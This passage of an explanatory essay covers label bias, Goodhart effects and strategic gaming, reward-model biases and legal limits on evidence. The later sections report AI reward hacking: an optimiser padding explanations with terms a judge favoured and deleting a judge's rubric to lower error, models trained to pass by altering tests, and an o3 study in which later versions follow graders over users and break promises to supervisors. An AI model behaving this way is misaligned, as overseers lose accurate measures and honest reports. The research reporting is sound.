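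A more recent experiment comes closer to the scholarship foundation's problem. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and created a biased proxy label by adding points for men and subtracting points for women. One model used 396 measures that admissions staff considered important, such as course grades and the strength of references. A second, "kitchen-sink" model added a general-purpose numerical summary of the full text. It predicted the biased scores better than the first model did, but was worse at predicting the original scores.

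Neither model received the applicant's gender, but a separate model could use the text summaries to tell a random man's application from a random woman's 99.6% of the time. A model using only these summaries could therefore reproduce the bias. When the bias was largest, adding 2.5 points for men and subtracting 2.5 for women, that model put almost no women in the top fifth of applicants.

### When more inputs still help

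Proxy labels do not always have this effect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that if the proxy label is the target plus noise, and the noise is independent of all the inputs, adding inputs cannot make the ideal predictions of the target worse. The noise need not average zero. If the foundation's readers marked every essay two points too low, with random lapses on top, the model's marks would also be too low, but that would be no reason to restrict its inputs. Extra inputs can mislead the model when the errors in the labels are correlated with something it can observe, as the tired readers' errors were with surnames.

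The strength of the proxy features also matters. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments on several standard datasets with increasing amounts of label bias. The four datasets whose inputs carried the most information about group membership had the worst fairness scores at maximum bias. In two datasets with weak proxy features, even maximum bias made no significant difference. Removing correlated inputs reduced unfairness where proxy features were strong.

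Leaving inputs out can also bias a system. When Islev and colleagues trained a model on the original scores, with no added bias, and gave it only the text summaries, it scored the male version of an application 0.67 points below the female version of the same application. This gap almost disappeared when they added the 396 measures. Their explanation is that the summaries missed some things that mattered for admission and were more common among women, so the model used signs of gender as a substitute.

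The largest practical difficulty is that the test requires information about the target. Designers can calculate how an input correlates with the proxy label, because they have data on both. They usually can't calculate how it correlates with the target, which they haven't recorded. Islev and colleagues, one of whom also wrote the 2024 paper, say that the paper offers no constructive method for choosing which inputs to remove. It does recommend being suspicious of inputs that seem to have no direct bearing on the risk, since these tend to add little accuracy on the target and may widen disparities. This advice is sensible, but it relies on someone's judgement about what has a direct bearing.

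### Better labels

The obvious alternative to removing inputs is to record the target itself, as Obermeyer and colleagues recommended for health care, where a model can learn to predict illness instead of spending. Where this is possible, it seems clearly better. Removing neighbourhood from the arrest model leaves the simple score with a correlation of 0.4 with neighbourhood, because the score still uses past arrests, which also reflect policing. Islev and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own list of approved measures. If women do more public service and the labels are biased against women, a model may give public service too little weight. Better labels would correct the weights on all the inputs at once.

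The cost of measuring the target is less of an obstacle when comparing two finished models, which takes fewer cases than training one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest recording the target for a small subset of cases and using it to decide which inputs to keep. The foundation could have careful readers re-mark a few hundred past essays in random order, without names, and then check whether the model with surnames or the one without them came closer to the new marks. If even this is impossible, designers can simulate the target under a range of assumptions, as in the felony study. If one model does better under every plausible assumption, they can choose it without knowing which assumption is true.

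There may be no better label for offending, since surveys and police records both miss crimes. A new label can also have its own bias. A count of chronic diseases, for example, may be too low for patients who rarely see a doctor.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proposes keeping the input and modelling how the label arises. Its statistical model treats the target as unknown and describes how the target and the inputs together produce the proxy label. In the same arrest example, this model predicted behaviour better than both the simple and the complex model at every strength of the link between neighbourhood and behaviour. It came close to a model trained on behaviour itself. But the researchers had given it starting estimates centred on the true values of the two strengths that arrest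 data can't reveal, and its accuracy fell when they supplied wrong values.

US survey data on diabetes provided another test of the method, because blood tests offer a check on the diagnoses. About 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. A model trained on diagnoses therefore underestimates everyone's risk, and including insurance status as an input makes it underestimate the risk of the uninsured even more. Overall accuracy was 85.8% with or without insurance status. Keeping insurance status and correcting for the two rates of missed diagnosis raised accuracy to 86.2%, about the same as training on the blood-test results. The overall gain is small, but the correction removes an error that was largest for the uninsured.

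The correction worked because other researchers had already measured how many diabetics go undiagnosed. Without such measurements, a designer can remove the input instead. This is a cruder remedy, but the designer needs to know only roughly how the input relates to the target and doesn't have to estimate the whole process that produced the labels.

### Why reward models come to favour length and style

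For a reward model, the target is the quality of an answer and the proxy label is people's choices. People choosing quickly may favour an answer that looks thorough or sounds expert. Reward models usually minimise something other than squared error, so the exclusion theorem applies to them only by analogy. But the same conditions are present, because the model takes the whole text as input and can weigh anything in it that helps predict the choices.

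Yang and colleagues showed this by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones. The phrase was unrelated to an answer's quality, but it now predicted which answer people had chosen. They tested reward models trained on this set on pairs in which preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to have the phrase. A standard reward model picked the preferred answer 59.2% of the time, down from 70.6% for one trained and tested on the original data. The accuracy of a causal reward model, which is designed to separate the reasons for a preference from features that merely occur alongside it, fell by only 1.7 points.

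Natural data contain weaker versions of the same pattern. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models, all trained on the same collection of human preferences. On average, more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the human judgments and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models preferred the wordier answer about 60% of the time, and across all five features they disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs.

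These opposite signs resemble the corollary's condition, but the corollary compares the target with the labels in the training data, while Bharadwaj and colleagues compare human judgments with the finished model's choices. Their human judges are also a fresh sample of human preference and only an approximate measure of quality. Jargon fits the theory fairly well. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time, but jargon was less popular in the controlled pairs, where little else differed. Jargon in the training data had presumably accompanied other things that people liked.

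List formatting does not fit this pattern. People chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time in the training data, and they preferred structure even more strongly in the controlled pairs. The reward models chose it 89.5% of the time, and their choices matched people's more often on this feature than on any other. If people find lists easier to read, a reward model that ignored formatting would leave out something they care about.

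Length may also be partly a proper reason to prefer an answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing the effect of length, acknowledges that people often rate detailed answers more highly and sometimes ask for long ones. The half-covariance rule suggests that some link between length and quality is not enough to justify the weight a system learns to give length from people's choices, because length may be linked much more weakly to quality than to those choices.

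Some developers have overcorrected for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and two versions of a correct one, averaging about 171 and 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length. None of the five did. The oldest design favoured the long version. Several newer ones, trained on data that their developers had selected to remove the preference for length, gave it lower scores and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Yang and colleagues likewise found that the standard reward models in their mathematics experiments gave longer answers lower scores. Reward models' scores still depend on length, but whether they favour long or short answers now varies with the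 model and its training data.

Correcting one feature can also shift the problem to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model using one of the newer reward models and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens, or word fragments, in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they were also worded more confidently. The model became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, although its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible. The reward model's other biases probably contributed, since Fein and colleagues had found that it, like the other four, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it came with an expression of doubt.

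Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction has worked, moved the bias elsewhere or gone too far, even if the real quality of every answer is known. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a model or select new answers, then checking the resulting answers for accuracy, length, confidence and flattery together.

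## What happens when those judged can change the inputs

In the scholarship example so far, applicants have written the same essays whatever the model rewards. If they start writing longer essays to score higher, length becomes weaker evidence of quality than it was in the files the model learned from. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control.

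Credit scores reward borrowers who use only a small share of their available credit. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, points out that borrowers can lower this share by spreading their spending over several cards, without becoming less likely to default.

### How much weight to give a feature that people can inflate

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies a judge who scores people on one such feature under a rule everyone knows. Each person has a quality, q, which the judge wants the score to match, and a skill at gaming, g. Gaming skill covers anything that makes inflating the feature easy or worthwhile for that person, such as access to coaching.

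The score is b times the feature, plus a constant. Inflating the feature by d therefore raises the score by bd. If this costs the person d²/(2g), the best choice is d = bg, and the judge sees

feature = q + bg.

Doubling the weight doubles the gaming. Suppose that quality and gaming skill are independent, that each has a variance of 1, and that the judge sets the constant so that scores are right on average. Measuring q and g from their averages, the error in a person's score is b(q + bg) − q, or b²g − (1 − b)q. The expected squared error is

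(1 − b)² + b⁴.

A naive designer collects data before announcing any rule. Nobody has a reason to game yet, so the feature equals quality exactly and the data support a weight of 1. Once the rule is in force, the error is 1, the same as if the designer had ignored the feature and given everyone the average score.

The designer might then collect new data and refit the model. When people are responding to a weight of b, the weight that best fits their data is 1/(1 + b²). After a year at full weight, the best fit is 0.5. People game less at 0.5, so the next year's best fit is 0.8, then 0.61, then 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at 0.68. That weight is the best fit to the data it produces, and its error is 0.318.

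A designer who allows for people's reactions from the start can do better by choosing b to minimise (1 − b)² + b⁴. This gives b = 0.59 and an error of 0.289. In each case, part of the error comes from gaming that obscures quality, and the rest comes from using a weight that does not fit the data.

| Weight on the feature | Error from gaming | Error from the wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
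| 0 (ignored) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (committed) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (best response) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A weight of 0.68 fits the data best, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit, while any resulting reduction in gaming helps immediately. More generally, Frankel and Kartik prove that in their model the best committed weight is above zero and below any positive best-response weight.

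Every weight between 0 and 1 beats both full use of the feature and a ban. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because here the judge's use of the observation changes what the judge observes. A designer who compared only full use with a ban would find no difference between them and might conclude that the feature was useless.

Keeping the weight at 0.59 is hard. Once people have responded to that weight, 0.74 fits their data best, and a judge who switched to it without warning would cut the error to 0.258. The gain would last until people learned of the change and gamed more. A foundation that automatically retrains its model on each year's essays makes this kind of switch every year. Competition makes it even harder to keep the weight low, since a bank that underuses credit data loses business to other banks. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to end up at the best-response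 weight.

The information loss in this model comes from differences in how much people game the feature. If everyone inflated it equally, the judge could subtract the same amount from each score. Coaching does more damage to a test when it is available to only some students. The loss is smaller if better students also tend to be better at gaming the test, although a judge who relies on that correlation is partly rewarding students for their families' money.

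The recommended discount is fairly modest. When quality and gaming skill are independent, the committed weight is at least about 79% of the best-response weight, however easy the feature is to game. Both weights approach zero as gaming gets easier. A judge who also cares about the effort people waste on gaming should commit to a lower weight.

The advice can also reverse. Skill at preparing for tests may also help a student do well in later courses, so gaming skill can be part of what a college wants to predict. With the numbers used here, the best committed weight rises above the best-response weight once gaming skill counts for more than about 38% of what the judge is trying to predict.

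### Several features and several tasks

Most judges can use more than one feature, and some features are easier to game than others. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on current use of credit, if the history is harder to manipulate.

Ball works out the weights for several features under three degrees of commitment. A lender who sees every feature and cannot commit ends up using the best-response weights. A lender who can commit to a rule does best. A lender who sees only a score from an intermediary such as FICO, the American credit-scoring company, falls between the two. This lender can adjust the score, so the intermediary has to choose one that the lender has no reason to adjust. The intermediary can still move weight away from a feature that people game, because a lender who sees only the total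 cannot move it back. To keep the score right on average, the intermediary gives some other feature more weight than the data justify.

This is an argument for hiding features from the person who makes the final decision, even features that properly affect the score. A lender who could see the features would reweigh them. Borrowers would anticipate this, which would make the features less informative.

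In one of Ball's examples, two features measure quality equally well, but people's skill at gaming the second varies twice as much as their skill at gaming the first. The weights and errors below follow from his model, with the variance of quality set to 1.

| Rule | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone games | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.395 |
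| Best response | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.377 |
| Lender sees only a score | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.376 |
| Committed rule | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.375 |
| Second feature barred | 0.42 | 0 | 0.544 |

Commitment adds very little in this example, where most of the improvement comes from refitting the weights after people have reacted. Barring the second feature is by far the worst choice, because even a gamed feature helps average out errors in the other. Larger differences in gaming skill would strengthen the case for a ban, but the best weight in this model never quite reaches zero.

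Ball argues that a score should underweight the features on which gaming skill varies most, and also those that would be most accurate if nobody gamed them. An accurate feature gets a large weight, which makes it worth gaming. As evidence that such adjustments work in practice, Ball cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule designed to account for manipulation outperformed one trained without considering it.

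A judge may have reason to give little weight even to a feature that nobody can fake. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the worker finds an hour's work equally hard whichever task it goes to, a bonus for the measured tasks draws hours away from the unmeasured ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. The students might really get better at the basic skills being tested, but teachers might spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on the scores, even if the scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to pay. This assumes that teachers will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. More generally,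 the harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the incentive for the measured one should be.

Another solution is to split the job. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus for results, and another could teach the rest for a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another.

### When the change is an improvement

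An applicant who learns that the foundation rewards clear argument might buy a template or learn to argue. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) distinguishes meaningful features, which cause the outcome, from features that people can change without directly affecting it. The people being judged prefer a rule that emphasises whatever is easiest to change, whether or not it is meaningful.

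The best weight for a feature depends a good deal on what people do to raise it. Suppose, in the worked case, that a fraction r of every increase in the feature is a real increase in quality. The expected squared error becomes (1 − b)² + b²(b − r)². If r is 0, this is the original problem and the best weight is 0.59. If half of each increase is real, the best weight is 0.78 and the error falls to 0.096. If all of it is real, full weight gives no error.

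Some people will choose to cheat even when they could improve. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), each person can manipulate a feature, improve honestly or do nothing. Beyond a certain point on the scale, people risk manipulation because it is easier, even though honest improvement would certainly get them accepted. A judge who wants them to improve has to consider how hard improvement is compared with manipulation, as well as whether improvement is possible.

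Encouraging improvement and measuring quality can call for different rules. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) distinguishes three aims: predicting outcomes accurately after people have responded, getting people to improve their outcomes as much as possible, and learning which features cause the outcomes. In its methods, the decision-maker tries a series of decision rules and observes how people respond to each. If people raise a feature when its weight goes up and their outcomes do not change, the feature was probably not a cause. Each change of rule is in effect an experiment on people whose loans or grades depend on the result, and past data alone could not replace it.

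### Optimising against a judge

Language models also adapt to their judges. Developers train them on a judge's scores, or generate several answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. Neither process requires the model to intend deception. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a measure can weaken its connection with the goal.

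Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. If a score is quality plus noise, selecting the highest-scoring answers favours high noise as well as high quality. When quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer's expected quality is half as far above average as its score. Selection still improves quality in this case, but by less than it raises scores. Every imperfect measure has this problem.

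In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes cases outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. Length might accompany quality in essays of 300 to 600 words but be a bad sign at 5,000. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure and thereby breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills may raise their scores on two tests but make each score a worse predictor of the other. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals, like the applicants in Frankel and Kartik's model. These mechanisms often occur together.

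In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a mild form of optimisation, a single choice among four answers. GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores. Choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, against about 25% for a random pick.

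The correlation was misleading because it mostly reflected differences between prompts. Some prompts received better answers than others from every model, and the judge's scores tracked this, but this doesn't help choose among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time. Landesberg found a similar pattern with other judges.

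Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked much better than having it score each one separately. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement, against 21.1% for separate scores. Some of the pairs were deliberately easy, which raised both figures, and the gains were less consistent in stricter tests with four answers. In the main test, the judge mostly failed to find the best answer, but its choices were no worse than chance.

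Repeated optimisation can do more damage, because many trials can reveal what a judge rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes commercial systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. One system checked contracts for breaches of company policy. An LLM judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much credit for certain stock terms. The optimiser then changed the instructions so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding breaches.

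Testing on new contracts would not have exposed this trick if the same judge had marked the results, because the boilerplate put the favoured terms in every explanation. The judge could then no longer use those terms to tell good explanations from bad ones.

In another case, the optimiser was supposed to bring a judge's ratings of software closer to reference ratings, some from human experts and the rest from a model calibrated to the experts. It replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could then no longer read the judge's answers, so it recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the version with no rubric as the best.

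Wahi's evidence is one engineer's account of small test sets, of 9 to 100 cases each, so it cannot show how common such failures are. Wahi proposes letting simple mechanical checks overrule the LLM judge, and planting test cases that no system could pass honestly, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

### Leaving something out of the objective

Training can go wrong even if a judge gives credit only for good things. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, presents a theorem about a robot that raises the attributes in its objective at the expense of those left out. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level.

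That might be tolerable if the lowest level were not very low. Under the theorem, it leads to disaster whenever two conditions hold, whichever attributes the designers chose to include. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each attribute, together with the real resources needed to increase it, help to ensure this. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

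The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens if they include any other pair of attributes instead.

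If the foundation trained a writing model to maximise accuracy, argument and clarity, originality could suffer, just as curiosity could in a school that pays teachers by test scores. A permit list keeps irrelevant features out of the judge's verdict, but it also lets the optimiser sacrifice unlisted qualities without penalty.

This is compatible with giving less weight to features that people can game. Credit utilisation matters only as evidence about a borrower, and a judge can safely reduce the weight on evidence that optimisation has made unreliable. But originality is part of what the foundation wants, and removing a valued attribute from the objective gives the optimiser a reason to degrade it.

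Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. This is difficult in practice because the designers may not know what they omitted. Alternatively, people can revise the objective at regular intervals as they see what is getting worse. The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues indefinitely, so stopping early can preserve the initial gains.

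### Models that respond to what their grader rewards

A trained model might not only pick up a judge's quirks but also adjust its behaviour to whatever it predicts the judge will reward. This is difficult to detect because, as long as the judge rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow their graders or their users by changing what the models treated as true about each. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which an automated grader rewarded one coding style and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy switched to the style that the grader rewarded in that copy's documents, the model was following the grader. The documents had to give the grader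 and users different preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on short programming problems, but the results were mixed on some longer tasks. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed much less during training.

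A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents reversed these preferences. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

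The late version broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after seeing those about task completion, so those documents did not make it dishonest. The large change came from documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty. It is encouraging that the behaviour was easy to change, but the result also suggests that the model would keep its promises only while it expected a grader to reward that.

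Training that rewards cheating seems to make models shift further towards a grader's preferred style. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by altering the tests. On short programming problems, one model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

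## How law limits what a decision-maker may consider

Courts and public authorities, like the scholarship foundation, see information they are not supposed to use in their decisions. Lawyers have been writing rules about this for centuries, and some exclude information that almost everyone agrees is predictive.

### Relevant evidence that a court keeps out

American federal courts start with a very low threshold for relevance. Under Rule 401, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. The rule requires predictive relevance but sets no minimum amount. A defendant's purchase of a revolver shortly before a shooting meets the test, although most people who buy revolvers never shoot anyone. The committee that drafted the rule quoted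 an old remark that a brick is not a wall, and thought any stricter standard unworkable.

Rule 402 admits all relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it, so the system is a block list. One item on the list, Rule 403, is a balancing test that lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time "substantially" outweigh its value as proof. Evidence whose dangers only slightly outweigh its value is therefore still admitted. The committee's notes define unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, often an emotional one.

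Rule 404 is stricter and bars evidence of a person's character used to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. It also bars past crimes offered as evidence of character, but a court may admit a past crime for another purpose, such as proving motive, knowledge or identity. Suppose a man is on trial for a burglary in which the burglar disabled a rare model of alarm, and he disabled the same model in an earlier break-in. The prosecutor may not use the earlier break-in to argue that he is the kind of person who commits burglary, but may use it to argue that he is one of the few people who knew how to disable that alarm. The judge can still exclude the evidence under Rule 403.

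Rule 404 thus forbids one inference from a fact but allows the fact to be used for others. Deleting an input from a model's training data is much less precise. A model trained with a column for past convictions will use it in whatever way improves its predictions, but deleting the column removes the legitimate inferences along with the forbidden one.

The rule doesn't apply when character is what the court has to decide. If someone sues a car owner for lending the car to an incompetent driver, the driver's competence is part of the claim. Other exceptions mostly favour defendants, who may offer evidence of their own good character, though the prosecutor may then rebut it. The committee conceded that this pattern is based more on history and experience than on logic.

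In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski separate rules such as Rule 403, which exclude evidence to make fact-finding more accurate, from rules that exclude evidence to serve some other policy. The privilege for conversations between lawyers and clients is of the second kind. Courts accept less accurate fact-finding so that clients will be frank with their lawyers, and Good's theorem is therefore no objection to the privilege.

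### Considering too much and considering too little

Courts that review the decisions of public authorities check both what the authority considered and what it ignored. The classic English case is *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation*, decided in 1947. A council had allowed a cinema to open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under 15, and the owners sued. Lord Greene held that an authority must consider the matters its governing statute requires it to and disregard irrelevant ones. His example of an unlawful decision was dismissing a teacher for having red hair. The council won because it could properly consider the welfare of children.

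Statutes seldom list everything that matters. English courts therefore recognise a category of considerations between those an authority must weigh and those it must not, which the authority may weigh or leave out. The UK Supreme Court applied this approach in 2020 in litigation over a third runway at Heathrow. An authority that leaves out such a consideration acts unlawfully only if the matter was so obviously material that ignoring it was irrational. This approach is more flexible than a block list or a permit list because it does not automatically include or exclude an unlisted consideration.

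In the leading American case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if, among other faults, it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider or entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem. The road safety agency had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. It withdrew the requirement because most carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach and that might therefore save few lives. The Court objected that the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

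Every factor the agency did weigh may have been proper, so a check for forbidden inputs would have found nothing wrong. Reviewing courts usually send a defective decision back instead of making their own. The agency may then reach the same result, provided it does so on a proper basis.

### A ban on scores from unrelated contexts

The European Union's AI Act limits inputs partly by where they came from. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) has prohibited certain AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The prohibition applies if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity.

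A record of missed loan payments, for example, is obviously connected to an application for credit, but not to a child's application for a school place. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of benefit fraud from data such as claimants' behaviour on social media or their performance at work. By contrast, the agency could use lawfully collected data relevant to allocating the benefit. The guidelines also allow ordinary credit scoring based on a customer's finances. They don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the article means.

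The effect of this part of the ban depends heavily on what "unrelated" means. If two contexts counted as related whenever data from one helped to predict outcomes in the other, this part would exclude only useless data, which a competent designer would mostly leave out anyway. To have much effect, it has to require some connection beyond prediction, and people will disagree about what that connection is.

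### Bentham's case for hearing everything

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought most exclusions of evidence were a mistake. In his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), he argued that to exclude evidence is to exclude justice. In his view, a court should refuse to hear evidence only when the expense, delay or distress of hearing it would outweigh the benefit. Legislators could advise judges to weigh weak or suspect testimony with caution, but they should not stop judges from hearing it. He would even have abolished lawyer-client privilege, which he thought mainly protected the guilty.

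Bentham's position still has supporters. Fisher (2023) repeats a report that Rupert Cross, the English authority on evidence, said in 1972 that he was working for the day when the law of evidence would be abolished. Bentham's argument resembles Good's theorem, which was proved much later, because both assume that a decision-maker can give weak evidence little weight.

The usual reason for excluding relevant evidence is that jurors can't be relied on to weigh it correctly. *A New Baseline for Character Evidence* (Simon-Kerr, 2023) quotes the US Supreme Court's explanation in *Michelson v. United States* that courts exclude evidence of bad character because it weighs too much with juries. This argument works only if jurors overvalue the evidence, the resulting errors do more harm than the errors from leaving it out, and a warning from the judge wouldn't correct the problem.

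The claim that jurors overvalue the evidence is the most doubtful of these. Sevier (2019), in *Legitimizing Character Evidence*, says that defenders of the ban offer no empirical proof of this claim, and suggests that policymakers consider lifting the ban. Goode (2024) would abolish the rule in civil cases, where a survey of decisions found that it too often kept out evidence jurors should have heard. An experiment in which a criminal record changes verdicts does not show that jurors overvalue the record, because it may deserve some weight and researchers would need to know how much.

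Character evidence can do harm even if jurors estimate the probabilities perfectly. The California Law Revision Commission, which the drafting committee quoted, warned that such evidence lets the fact-finder reward good people and punish bad ones regardless of what they did in the case at hand. A juror who does this has the wrong objective, like the recruiter who favours friends.

### Evidence that would have been the same anyway

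Some evidence is suspect even when everyone weighs it correctly. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a standard pair of cases in which a bus injures someone. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The company is equally likely to own the bus in both cases, but courts will readily base a finding on the witness and typically refuse to base one on the market share alone.

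Enoch and colleagues attribute the difference to a property they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. A court relying on market share would still have blamed Blue Bus, because the company's share would still have been 70%.

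Lotteries produce the same intuition outside the law. Suppose your ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Most people would say that after the draw, but before you hear the result, you don't know you have lost. Now suppose your ticket had better odds, but you read in a newspaper that other numbers won. You may then know that you have lost, even if the chance of a misprint means the probability that you won is also one in a million. The newspaper would probably have printed different numbers if you had won.

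None of this shows that a court should care about knowledge. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. System A convicts only on evidence that amounts to knowledge, or meets some similar standard. System B is less philosophically respectable but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing A would be a kind of fetishism, and conclude that the law should not trade accuracy for knowledge.

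They base their own defence of the distinction on incentives, generalising an argument that the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico made about character evidence. People have a reason to obey the law only if obeying it makes punishment less likely. When a person decides whether to obey, their record and character are already fixed. The more a verdict depends on that record and character, the less it depends on what the person does next.

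A variant of another standard case shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. A thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten have bought tickets. A ticket costs 20, and the penalty for gatecrashing is 100. One court relies on a camera that is right about each person 90% of the time. Another relies on the statistic that 99% of the people there are gatecrashers, and holds everybody liable.

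| | Expected cost of buying a ticket | Expected cost of gatecrashing |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 20 + 10 = 30 | 90 |
| Statistic | 20 + 100 = 120 | 100 |

Buying a ticket is cheaper than gatecrashing if the court relies on the camera, but not if it relies on the statistic, because honest people then pay the penalty as well as the ticket price. Yet for this crowd the statistic is right about 99% of people, compared with only 90% for the camera. A court that wanted the fewest errors tonight would therefore choose the statistic, which would give everyone a reason to gatecrash the next event. Good's assumption that using an observation does not change the facts fails here, as it does with the gaming of essay length.

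The incentive argument applies only where people know roughly how courts decide and can act on that knowledge. It also applies unevenly in the bus case. If a court held Blue Bus liable for every accident involving an unidentified bus, Blue Bus would still save money by driving carefully, and only its smaller rivals would lose that incentive. Enoch and colleagues still rest their legal conclusions on incentives. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper responding to readings of their work, repeats that the philosophical account of sensitivity does not by itself justify conclusions about evidence law.

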